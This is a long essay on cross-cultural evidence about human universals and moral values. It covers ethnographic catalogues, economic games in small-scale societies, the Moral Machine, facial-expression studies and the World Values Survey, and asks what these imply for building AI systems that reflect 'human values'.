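The entries least likely to have exceptions give the least guidance. Almost no discovery would disprove "has rules about property", but an AI system couldn't use that entry to decide whether a widow may sell her late husband's field. A rule specific enough to decide this wouldn't hold in societies with different inheritance customs.

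Scholars can preserve the claim that a behaviour is universal by defining it more vaguely, as the case of marriage shows. Among the Nayar of southern India, a girl traditionally went through a short ritual with one man and later had children with visiting partners, who lived elsewhere. In 1959 the anthropologist Kathleen Gough argued that the Nayar did have marriage, but she had to redefine it as a relationship between a woman and one or more other people that gives her children full standing in society. Her definition covers the Nayar but leaves out living together, a husband's duties and anyone's consent.

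Some more specific entries, such as aggression, lying, revenge and ethnocentrism, would be bad guides. Brown uses universals as evidence about human nature and doesn't offer the list as a standard. He says he would now reconsider counting the Oedipus complex as universal, and that researchers have debated and revised the universals of colour naming he reported.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

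Brown's book provided no systematic data, so Curry and colleagues treat its moral entries as hypotheses. They tested their own theory, "morality-as-cooperation", that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do.

Suppose two equally strong people want a fruit tree worth 10 to either of them, and the loser of a fight over it would end up 30 worse off (invented figures). If they fight, each can expect (10 − 30)/2 = −10. If they share the fruit equally, each gets 5. They also do better than fighting if one backs down after a show of strength, or if whoever had the tree first keeps it. On this theory, people therefore come to praise bravery, deference, fair division and respect for property. Three other problems, concerning relatives, teamwork and exchange,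 lead them to praise helping kin, helping one's group and returning favours. The example shows why people would want some rule about the tree, but not which rule they would choose.

Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. The two sets of codes matched in 87% of decisions. Most of these were easy cases in which a behaviour was simply absent, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

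κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which coders agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The result was 0.58, which is usually described as moderate and implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. For fair division it was only 0.14, because the third coder counted any sharing while the other two counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed.

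The table gives their final counts. Its last column comes from *Moral universals*, a follow-up in which Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies.

| Behaviour | Example from the coding rules | Paragraphs approving | Societies of 60, by hand | Share of 256 societies, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Caring for a frail relative | 214 | 47 (78%) | 80% |
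| Helping one's group | Going to war to defend it | 127 | 44 (73%) | 90% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 151 | 43 (72%) | 74% |
| Bravery | Withstanding pain | 101 | 32 (53%) | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying people of higher rank | 133 | 35 (58%) | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | Compromising over a border | 17 | 9 (15%) | 47% |
| Respecting property | Not stealing | 218 | 54 (90%) | 78% |

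Of 962 moral judgements in the hand-coded paragraphs, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. However, in seven other passages the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

This is strong evidence that few societies condemn these behaviours, but it doesn't show that every society praises them. No behaviour was reported in all 60 societies, and the average society had evidence of 4.4 of the seven. Curry and colleagues attribute much of the missing evidence to patchy reports, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had evidence of more behaviours. But the correlation was 0.43, so the amount of text accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

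The lack of counterexamples is also more convincing for some behaviours than for others, because the number of societies sampled varies. If a share p of all societies disapproved of a behaviour, a random sample of n societies would include none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability at 5% gives the largest share that the sample can't reasonably rule out. That share is about 5% for respecting property, with 54 societies, and about 28% for dividing disputed resources, with nine.

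The coding rules may also have biased the results towards approval. A paragraph that only mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as praise, but these are an ethnographer's English words and can imply approval that the people described never expressed.

### Counting words in 256 societies

For the follow-up, Alfano and colleagues listed English words for each of the seven virtues and the opposing vices, then counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. They used the hand-coded societies to turn the counts into predictions for 196 new societies. The frequency of moral words differed only slightly between regions, or between foragers, herders and farmers. They call this evidence for moral universalism.

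That claim is too strong because the method makes many mistakes. Of the 579 hand-coded paragraphs that the computer flagged as praising help for kin, people had coded only 110 that way. The computer also estimated that 58% of the original 60 societies valued fair division, compared with 15% when people did the coding. Alfano and colleagues report these errors and argue that the computer probably overcounts to a similar degree in the new societies, so the true figures there should resemble those for the first 60. This is plausible, but nobody has checked it by hand.

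A word count also can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". The word lists reflect the culture of the academics who wrote them. The family virtues include "supermom", and the vices include "helicopter parent" and "deadbeat dad". Curry is an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent test of his theory.

One ethnographer reported that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Another described Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and a third found that Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as one moral value outweighing another. This explains the thefts well, because they displayed courage, but it fits the !Kung less well, because according to their ethnographer they had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. They may still admire other kinds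 of courage.

### Who counts as kin, and which duty wins

According to a popular summary of the 60-society study on the website TVOL (2018), everyone agrees that it is right to promote the common good. People can agree on that and still disagree about who shares in the good, just as they can agree on helping kin and disagree about who counts as kin. In Islamic law, a woman who nurses another woman's baby becomes its kin, and her own children may not marry that child. Elsewhere, nursing creates no such tie. The study's coding rules refer to "family members" without defining the term, and they count respect for property even if it applies only within one's own group.

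Some societies may count animals as kin. Two critics, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, cited the Indian prohibition on killing cows as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied in print that it might be a rule about family, since Hindus call the cow their mother. If so, an AI system told to help people's kin would need to know a great deal about each community before it could act.

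The philosopher David Wong doubts that any framework can justify a single correct answer to every serious conflict between duties. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father, though both men would have agreed that loyalty to family is good.

In their original paper, Curry and colleagues proposed a general test based on whether an act promotes cooperation on a larger scale. Bank robbers who stay loyal to one another fail it. But they acknowledged that they couldn't measure how societies settle conflicts between values. Their impression was that societies rank the seven values differently, and that some put family ahead of the group while others put the group first. They expect the ranking to depend on which problems of cooperation people face most often. Their reply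 doesn't directly address the conflict between family and justice.

Smith and Kurzban argued that people don't apply the test, since most think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Curry and colleagues answered that morals are conditional rules, not open-ended calculations of the best outcome. Their answer is a reasonable account of how people think, but it makes the test less useful for settling conflicts.

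The seven values are one-sided in the case of the woman deciding about marriage. Helping family and respecting elders both support her parents' choice, and none of the seven covers deciding how to live one's own life. Wong asked whether the list could accommodate personal autonomy. Curry and colleagues replied that a fulfilling life may require autonomy, but that only cooperative goals are moral. They also suggested that their theory could explain why some people consider it "honorable" to punish a daughter who elopes, though, as with the plough and women's jobs, explaining a belief gives no reason to share it.

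### The Northern Aché and dance

Brown wrote in 2004 that all societies have music and dance. In *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (2025), the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill described an apparent exception, a people of eastern Paraguay who lived by foraging until the 1970s. Hill spent 122 months with the Northern Aché between 1977 and 2020 and never saw them dance, or sing to a baby. Parents calmed infants with playful speech, smiles and funny faces. Adults did sing, but alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women mostly about dead relatives.

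A visitor who stayed for a month could easily have missed a dance, but someone who stayed for ten years in total is much less likely to have missed one. Lullabies would be even harder to miss in camps where families live close together.

Singh and Hill think the ancestors of the Northern Aché danced and sang to babies, and that these customs died out when the population shrank or after people settled on reservations. They don't conclude that the Northern Aché lack the capacity to dance. This history is an inference, since nobody recorded the loss of dancing, but it is plausible because the Guaraní, who speak related languages, have well-known ritual dances. The Northern Aché had also lost the ability to make fire, so they could be one of the exceptions that make fire-making a near universal.

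If the explanation is right, dance and lullabies depend on a tradition, unlike smiling, which children develop without one to copy. Dance would be a near universal that people could lose and still be able to learn again. A catalogue that recorded only whether a behaviour was present would not show this difference.

### Societies of the last three centuries

The sources for the 60-society study appeared between 1704 and 2009, half of them in 1967 or later. By then, colonial governments, missionaries and traders had already changed many of the societies that ethnographers described. The Azande of central Africa are one of the 60. When the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied them in the 1920s, British officials had reduced the power of Azande rulers and moved many of the people into settlements along roads. The Pawnee, also in the sample, had been forced from Nebraska to what is now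 Oklahoma in the 1870s.

Colonial rule also creates a larger version of Galton's problem. Choosing societies from different regions helps when neighbours have influenced one another, but much less when the same few empires and religions have reached every region. A people in Africa and a people in the Pacific might both condemn theft partly because missionaries taught them both the Ten Commandments.

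Brown has a good reply, for at least some universals, to the objection that societies borrowed them from one another. In the 1930s, Australian prospectors filmed their first meeting with people in an isolated valley of highland New Guinea. The two groups had a lot in common despite striking differences, and borrowing could hardly explain much of what they shared. Still, both groups lived in the twentieth century, and highland New Guineans had been farming for thousands of years, so the similarities may not extend to earlier periods or to people who didn't farm.

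A behaviour shared by all recent societies may be very old, but it may also have spread later or arisen separately in many places. Comparing recent societies can't always show which happened. Brown's best-authenticated examples of ancient universals are toolmaking, the use of fire and cooking, which all leave physical traces, unlike a belief that people should return favours.

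## Experiments that compare people across societies

Catalogues of universals depend on an ethnographer's description of a people and a coder's reading of that description. Experimenters try to avoid both steps by giving people in different societies the same task and recording what they do. The results are easier to compare, provided the task means much the same thing to all participants.

### The case against the usual participants

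Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, reviewed comparative experiments on perception, reasoning, fairness and the self, and introduced the acronym WEIRD. The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett had already found that 68% of participants in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's people. Henrich and colleagues went further and argued that the usual participants are a narrow group who, on many tasks, are also at the extreme end of the human range, which makes them an especially poor basis for statements about humans in general.

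The best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has them reversed. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues adjusted the lines until people in 16 societies judged them equal. American undergraduates needed one line about a fifth longer, more than any other group, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among square corners learn to see such angles as signs of depth. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed this in 2025, because some animals also see the illusion, and so do people born blind soon after surgery gives them sight. The differences between societies may be real, but growing up among square corners can't be the whole explanation for the illusion.

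Another experiment in the review is relevant to the woman whose parents have found her a husband. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found in 1999 that European-American children liked a task more, and did better at it, when they made some trivial choices about it themselves. Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted made the choices. A chatbot built on the assumption that everyone cares most about decisions they make alone would treat the European-American children as the standard.

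Henrich and colleagues reviewed abilities and motives that researchers had assumed to be the same everywhere. They left out personal values because everyone expects those to vary, so the review provides less evidence about values than people often suppose. They took no position on whether culture, surroundings or genes caused the differences they found. They also listed similarities. People in every population tested came to understand that someone else can hold a false belief, although the age at which children passed the test ranged from 4 to at least 9.

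### How far sampling has changed

Psychologists have been quicker to become careful about their claims than to change whom they study. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined all the research on people that six leading journals published in 2024 and found that 59% of samples came from the United States. This is nine percentage points lower than Arnett's figure, though the comparison is rough because the journals and counting methods differ. If the share keeps falling by nine points every two decades, it will take more than a century to reach the American share of the world's population, about 4%.

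Research samples can become less American without becoming more culturally varied. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which other English-speaking and Western European countries made up for the decline in the American share. In the paper's own count of 1,293 samples in British Psychological Society journals from 2021 to 2023, 8.7% came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which together have roughly a third of the world's people. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found limited progress in cultural diversity, though researchers had become more cautious in their inferences.

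*There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research* (Sherman, 2024) defends convenience samples, the people whom a researcher can easily recruit. The defence works for some purposes. If a theory predicts that all humans behave in a certain way, a clear failure of that prediction among students in Ohio counts against it, even without tests elsewhere. A successful prediction in Ohio is less informative, because the theory might still fail in other places. AI developers who use psychology to learn what people in general want nearly always rely on successful predictions.

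### Dividing money with a stranger

Economists once thought they had found a universal sense of fairness in the ultimatum game. Suppose an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, 100 shillings to share with an anonymous responder. She offers him 30. If he accepts, he gets 30 and she keeps 70, but if he refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept even one shilling, so a proposer who expects this and also cares only about money should offer no more than that.

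A large offer can still be selfish if the proposer fears a refusal. If responders accept an offer of x shillings with probability p(x), she can expect to earn

(100 − x) × p(x)

Suppose a proposer offers a responder part of 100 shillings, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. In this invented example, all responders would accept 50 shillings, 80% would accept 30 and 30% would accept 10. The proposer can then expect to keep 50 shillings on average if she offers 50, 56 if she offers 30 and 27 if she offers 10. A selfish proposer who knew these odds would choose to offer 30 out of these three options. If she offered 50 instead, she would give up 6 shillings of expected income and leave the responder better off.

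Students in industrial countries typically offer 40 to 45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report what happened when field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Altogether 564 pairs played, for stakes worth at least a day's wages. These are some of the results:

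| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia | 57% | Responders saw only invented offers |
| Aché, recently settled foragers in Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Gnau, foragers and gardeners in Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, gardeners in Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, foragers in Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, gardeners in Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
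| Quichua, gardeners in Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Responders differed across societies as much as proposers did. Nearly half the offers to Tsimane responders were 30% or less, and they accepted every one. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or below. The Gnau and the neighbouring Au refused offers of more than half about as often as smaller ones.

Offers tended to be higher where people traded more and depended more on cooperation outside the family. The team ranked each society on payoffs to cooperation (PC) and on an index of market integration (AMI), which combined trade with settlement size and political complexity. The line that best fitted the average offers was

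average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × PC + 0.012 × AMI

For the Machiguenga, whose families are almost entirely self-sufficient (PC = 1, AMI = 4.5), the model predicts an average offer of 34%. For Lamalera, where large crews hunt whales together (PC = 7, AMI = 9), it predicts 52%. Both actual averages were more extreme than predicted, but the two rankings together accounted for 47% of the variation in offers between societies.

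This result doesn't show that markets make people fair, though newspapers have reported it that way. The fieldworkers ranked the societies by comparing notes and lining themselves up in order, and Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell which way the causation runs. Trade also rose with settlement size and political complexity, so the data can't separate their effects. Within societies, people who worked for wages mostly offered no more than their neighbours did, and Tsimane villagers nearer the market town were no more generous than those in remote villages. Offers seem to depend more on a group's customs than on an individual's experience of buying and selling. The 2010 review describes a later round of games that again linked higher offers to market integration, and also to membership of a world religion.

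### Different motives or a different game

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that psychologists recruit too narrowly but doubt that the games reveal deep psychological differences. They suggest that people may have the same motives but understand the situation differently. It is odd for a stranger to hand someone a day's wages and ask them to divide it, so players have to decide what the situation resembles.

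The field reports give this objection a good deal of support. In Au and Gnau villages, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward time, perhaps by asking for political support. A man who refuses 60% of the money may want to avoid a bad deal, just as a student in Pittsburgh does. In Lamalera, where a designated person divides each whale among crew members, sailmakers and others, proposers may have thought of the money as a catch to be shared. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game, in which players contribute to a common fund, they called it "the *harambee* game", after the local collections for a school or road, and gave generously.

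Incentives and confusion about the rules explain less of the variation in offers. In one Ecuadorian community, researchers paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%, although the two groups often intermarry. The prospect of refusal can't account for this gap, though only about 15 people from each group made offers. Researchers also tested whether players understood the rules, and education did not consistently predict offers. When Joseph Henrich used the same procedure with Machiguenga villagers and with students in Los Angeles, the villagers offered 26% and the students 48%.

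Two findings therefore hold despite the objection. Groups behave differently under the same rules, and proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any of the 15 societies. But the results don't show that the Machiguenga care less about fairness than Californians, because the game never measured how they treat people they know. Someone who keeps most of the money may be saving it for her children. Henrich himself made a similar point in an article for Evonomics, an economics website, where he wrote that the experiments draw on norms for brief dealings in cash, "not generosity to family or loyalty to friends".

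This distinction matters when machines are used to infer people's values from their choices. A system given only the game results would infer that the Gnau dislike generosity. A better inference would require information about gifts and debts among the Gnau, which more rounds of the games would not provide.

### Whether it matters that someone meant it

If a man pours insecticide into a village's water because he believes it is harmless, many readers will think him much less guilty than one who means to poison people. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, tested how widely people share that judgement. They read short stories about poisoning, theft, violence and forbidden food to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, varying whether the person in the story acted on purpose or by accident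 or mistake. Participants rated how bad the act was and whether the person deserved punishment.

People in Los Angeles almost completely excused harm caused by a reasonable mistake, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some places, they judged a person who poisoned someone by mistake nearly as harshly as one who did it deliberately. On Yasawa, a Fijian island, intentions made almost no difference to people's judgements. Barrett and colleagues suggested that the pattern in industrial societies may reflect fairly recent norms rather than a built-in feature of moral judgement.

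The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to the study, which Clark Barrett led, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016). He noted that Yasawans had mostly pointed to the middle of a five-point scale whatever the story said, perhaps because they thought this was the proper way to answer a visitor's questions. The theft in the story was also between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories could explain "some, much, or all" of the variation, but that carefully collected data were worth publishing before anyone could explain them.

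Barrett later narrowed his conclusion. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that no known society ignores intentions altogether. Every society in the 2016 study accepted some reasons as excuses, including self-defence. Differences between societies in how bad they considered each kind of act also accounted for about twice as much variation in judgements as differences in how much weight they gave to intention overall.

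*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes a community in Madagascar that considers intent when judging some wrongs but not others. People there believe that incest brings crop failure and the deaths of children even if the couple did not know they were related. But they distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, and killing it on purpose, which calls for a village assembly. Western law also disregards intent for some offences. In many places, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a child commits an offence even if the child looked 20.

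The original claim that some peoples disregard intention has not held up well. The more modest finding that people everywhere can take intention into account, but that communities differ over which wrongs it excuses, has held up. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* also found a shared pattern. People in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to judge a wrong less harshly if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. The participants' shared way of judging gives different verdicts in different places, so it is a poor source of common rules.

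### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment of this kind, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected almost 40 million decisions about self-driving cars from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied in nine ways, including number of people, age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

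Because the computer varied these features at random, the team could estimate the effect of each one separately. To measure the effect of age, for instance, they compared how often visitors spared younger and older characters. If visitors had spared the young 70% of the time and the old 30% (invented figures), the effect would be 40 percentage points.

Three preferences were strong around the world: for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. To study differences, the researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants according to how similar their answers were. They named the three clusters Western, Eastern and Southern:

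- The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster included Japan and Taiwan, and also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving the young was much weaker there.
- The Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin American countries and some with French influence. Participants there showed a stronger preference for saving the young and for saving women, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets.

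Some of these differences could come from shared motives in different surroundings. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Where a city has few crossings, people who want to get home have to walk through traffic, so crossing illegally is weak evidence of carelessness. This explanation doesn't easily account for the differences over age, which have no obvious link to roads.

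The sample is a more serious problem. The participants were whoever found the website, could read one of its ten languages and wanted to play. Those who answered questions about themselves were mostly young men with a college education. Around half the world's people were offline at the time, and collecting 40 million decisions reduces random error but can't show what those people would have chosen. Researchers have put similar dilemmas to people in remote communities. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua were very willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but one community can't represent everyone who was offline.

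The website also gave participants no option to treat two people equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that when this option was available, most participants chose it in comparisons by age, sex or status. Because the original design forced a choice, its results couldn't distinguish a slight preference from a firm conviction. A German government commission had already ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable accidents. A preference for saving the young may be widespread when people have to pick someone, but that doesn't mean they would want it built into cars.

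The finding that people prefer to save more lives rather than fewer holds up best. It appeared in all three clusters, and it doesn't require ranking people by their characteristics. It is also the least informative finding, since engineers could have predicted it without data on 40 million decisions.

### Faces among people with little outside contact

Charles Darwin thought that people everywhere express emotions in the same ways, but by the twentieth century they could have learned the same expressions from films and photographs. In the late 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman therefore worked with the Fore of highland New Guinea, many of whom had seen no films and had met few outsiders.

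Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the main results in 1971. A Fore adult heard a very short story, such as one about a man whose child had died, and chose the matching face from three photographs. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The 189 adults did far better than that for most emotions, though they didn't reliably separate fear from surprise. Fore people also posed expressions for the camera, and American students could identify most of them.

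Henrich and colleagues report that, in a later analysis pooling studies from many countries, shared recognition of facial expressions accounted for 58% of the variation in results and cultural differences for 9%. They list basic facial expressions among the similarities between peoples, and describe the sample of small-scale societies behind this claim as small but convincing.

Critics think the task gave away much of the answer. Someone who knows the story is sad, and sees that one of the three faces is smiling and another is scowling, can find the right photograph by elimination. In 2014, Maria Gendron and colleagues removed this help by asking Himba herders in Namibia to sort a pile of photographs of faces by what each person was feeling. The participants made piles of smiling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but they didn't reliably separate the anger, disgust and sadness that Americans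 are supposed to see.

Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that many Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a wide-eyed, gasping face as angry or threatening, while Western participants saw fear. Different sorting habits couldn't easily explain this result, because the islanders agreed fairly well with one another about what the face meant.

The shared-motives objection is weaker here in one respect. People might feel the same fear in New Guinea and New York but show it differently, or show it in the same way but describe it differently. Neither possibility would support the claim that an observer anywhere can read the emotion from the face. People from distant societies do agree about some expressions, especially smiles, more than chance would predict, but the idea that each of six emotions has its own facial expression, which everyone recognises without prompting, doesn't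 hold up.

Supporters of universality also have newer evidence. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to find 16 kinds of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries. The same expressions tended to accompany similar events, such as fireworks or weddings, across 12 regions of the world. The result is impressive because nobody was posing for an experimenter. But the network had learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, and people who upload videos have usually watched many other people's videos, so the study can't show whether people isolated from other cultures share the same expressions, which is what Ekman went to the Fore to test.

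For a system that reads emotions from faces, recognition by human observers isn't even the main issue. The system has to know how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose that staff in a call centre are angry 5% of the time, and that they scowl in 30% of those moments and in 5% of the rest (the last figure and the rate of anger are invented). Then

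P(angry | scowling) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24

Even if it detected every scowl perfectly, a system that treats scowls as anger would be wrong about three quarters of the time when it flagged anger, and it would miss 70% of real anger. Developers could more honestly sell it as a scowl detector. The EU recital that cites cultural variation in expressions is well supported, but adding faces from more countries to the training data would not solve the problem, because facial expressions are only loosely linked to feelings even within a single office.

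### What the label "WEIRD" hides

The acronym WEIRD drew attention to a real imbalance, but it divides humanity into one described group and a remainder whose members have little in common. In the ultimatum game, Lamalera's whale hunters offered more than American students and the Machiguenga offered less, so the claim that non-WEIRD people make low offers would be true of only some non-WEIRD societies. The Hadza and the Aché both have a foraging tradition, yet the Hadza refused nearly a quarter of offers and the Aché refused none.

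Some differences in behaviour also don't follow the division between Western and non-Western societies. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in many cities play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish one another. In about half the cities, many students paid to punish people who had contributed more than they had. This was rare among students in the United States, Britain and Australia, and equally rare in the Chinese sample. A researcher who compared only the American and Chinese students would have concluded that such punishment is rare everywhere.

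Two-country comparisons are common. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* analysed nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects, and found that research outside the West concentrates on East Asian societies with a Confucian heritage. Pacific Island, Caribbean, Central Asian and Middle African societies are almost absent from it. Much of what psychologists say about "non-Western" thinking is therefore about people in Japan, China and Korea. These societies are educated and industrialised, and Japan and South Korea are also rich and democratic.

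Calling this research "Western" also overstates how well it represents Westerners. Replication Index, a psychologist's blog, points out that the participants behind many "Western" findings were mostly white, middle-class American college students. Those studies are weak evidence about a retired miner in Wales or a Somali nurse in Minneapolis, though both live in WEIRD societies.

Researchers can avoid most of this by naming the people they studied, the place and the year, as the better field studies do. It would also help if AI companies described their raters this way. A company that added raters in Tokyo and Seoul to a panel in California could truthfully say that half its raters were non-Western, and still have nobody from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

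## Surveys of values and tests of language models against them

In surveys, people say directly what they think is good or important. If they understand the questions and answer honestly, this gets closer to their values than experiments, which record how people handle a task set by a stranger. To find out whether an AI system shares "human values", researchers often compare its answers with those in the World Values Survey, so their conclusions depend on which people and questions that survey includes.

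### How a country gets a position on the map

The World Values Survey began in 1981. Interviewers in each participating country question a representative sample of adults, usually face to face at home. By 2020, the survey and a sister project, the European Values Study, had together covered 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 people, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020). The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has about 280 items on subjects such as trust, religion, corruption and immigration.

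The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed part of this material into a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as trust, tolerance and taking part in politics. The vertical axis, the scale Morris used, runs from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values. The World Values Survey's announcement of the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions.

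Ten items determine a country's position. Eight ask about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indexes, one of political priorities and one of the qualities that people want children to learn. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, set out the calculation:

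1. Turn each answer into a number, subtract the average for all respondents and divide by the standard deviation. This puts a four-point question and a ten-point question on the same footing.
2. Use principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of the ten answers that capture the most variation. Keep the first two combinations, and rotate them so that each one depends mainly on a few questions.
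3. Rescale the two scores to fit the published map: horizontal = 1.81 × first score + 0.38, and vertical = 1.61 × second score − 0.01.
4. Average the results for everyone interviewed in the country.

For example, a country whose people average −1 on the first score and 0.5 on the second would be at about (−1.4, 0.8), which is on the survival side and slightly secular.

The choice of questions affects what the map can show. The index about children sets independence and determination against obedience and religious faith, so parents who want all four score in the middle, as do parents who want none. Signing a petition counts towards self-expression, but it requires a government that accepts petitions, just as national pride requires a nation. A Palaeolithic forager could not have answered either question, and might have been equally puzzled by the one about God. The label "secular-rational"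 also favours one side, since many theologians think they reached their beliefs by reasoning.

### Who has no position on the map

The survey's data start in 1981 and cover about four decades. Even its oldest respondents grew up in the twentieth century, so it can't show what most people who have ever lived thought.

Small-scale societies are almost absent for a different reason. Surveys sample the groups within a country roughly in proportion to their size. The Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, number a little over a thousand in a country of more than 60 million. If every Tanzanian were equally likely to be interviewed, a sample of 1,200 would have only about a 3% chance of including a Hadza person.

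A national average also hides disagreement within the country. India's 1.4 billion people share one point on the map, although a nurse in Kerala and a landowner in Rajasthan may disagree about marriage more than the average Indian and the average Brazilian do. Zhou and colleagues describe the survey as representing a country's mainstream views, not all of them. The samples cover private households, so they also leave out people who live in prisons, in barracks or on the street.

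Despite these limits, the survey is probably the best available for comparing adults who live in present-day states. But a model that matched it perfectly would match only the averages of recent national populations, not humanity as a whole.

### "Which humans?"

In 2023, *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues at Harvard, used the survey to challenge the habit of comparing AI systems with "humans" in general. The team put the survey's questions to OpenAI's GPT, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The cleaned data had 262 variables.

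GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Its answers were farthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

For the best-known result, the team calculated how well GPT's answers correlated with the average human answers in each of the 65 nations. They then compared these similarity scores with an index of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −.70, so GPT's answers tended to resemble people's less the further their culture was from that of the United States. Cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in the scores across those 49 nations.

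The resemblance correlated even more strongly with wealth and development, at .85 for both income per person and the UN's Human Development Index. Rich countries also produce more of the internet's text, so these correlations can't separate the influence of American culture from that of wealth and internet access.

The team also tried tasks that don't ask about values. In one, GPT had to say which two of three things belonged together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People who pair hair with beard sort by category, which is more common in Western countries, while people who pair hair with shampoo go by how things are used. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In another task, GPT had to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits and activities, as Westerners tend to, and few family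 ties or social roles. The second result is more troubling for a general-purpose chatbot, because the task asked about the average person and most people are not Western.

### What follows from measuring distance from the United States

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues created the index of cultural distance, which can use any country as its reference point, and they have also published a version that uses China. Using the United States makes sense for measuring how American a model is, but it has three consequences that are easy to miss.

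The index measures how much a society differs from the United States but not in what ways. Two societies far from the United States may therefore have little in common with each other, a weakness the index shares with the WEIRD label. A model could become "less WEIRD" on this scale without becoming more like any particular society.

It also makes the United States the most WEIRD country by definition. But Americans are more religious than people in most other rich democracies, and several European countries score higher on standard measures of democracy. A scale that started from Denmark would order the countries differently.

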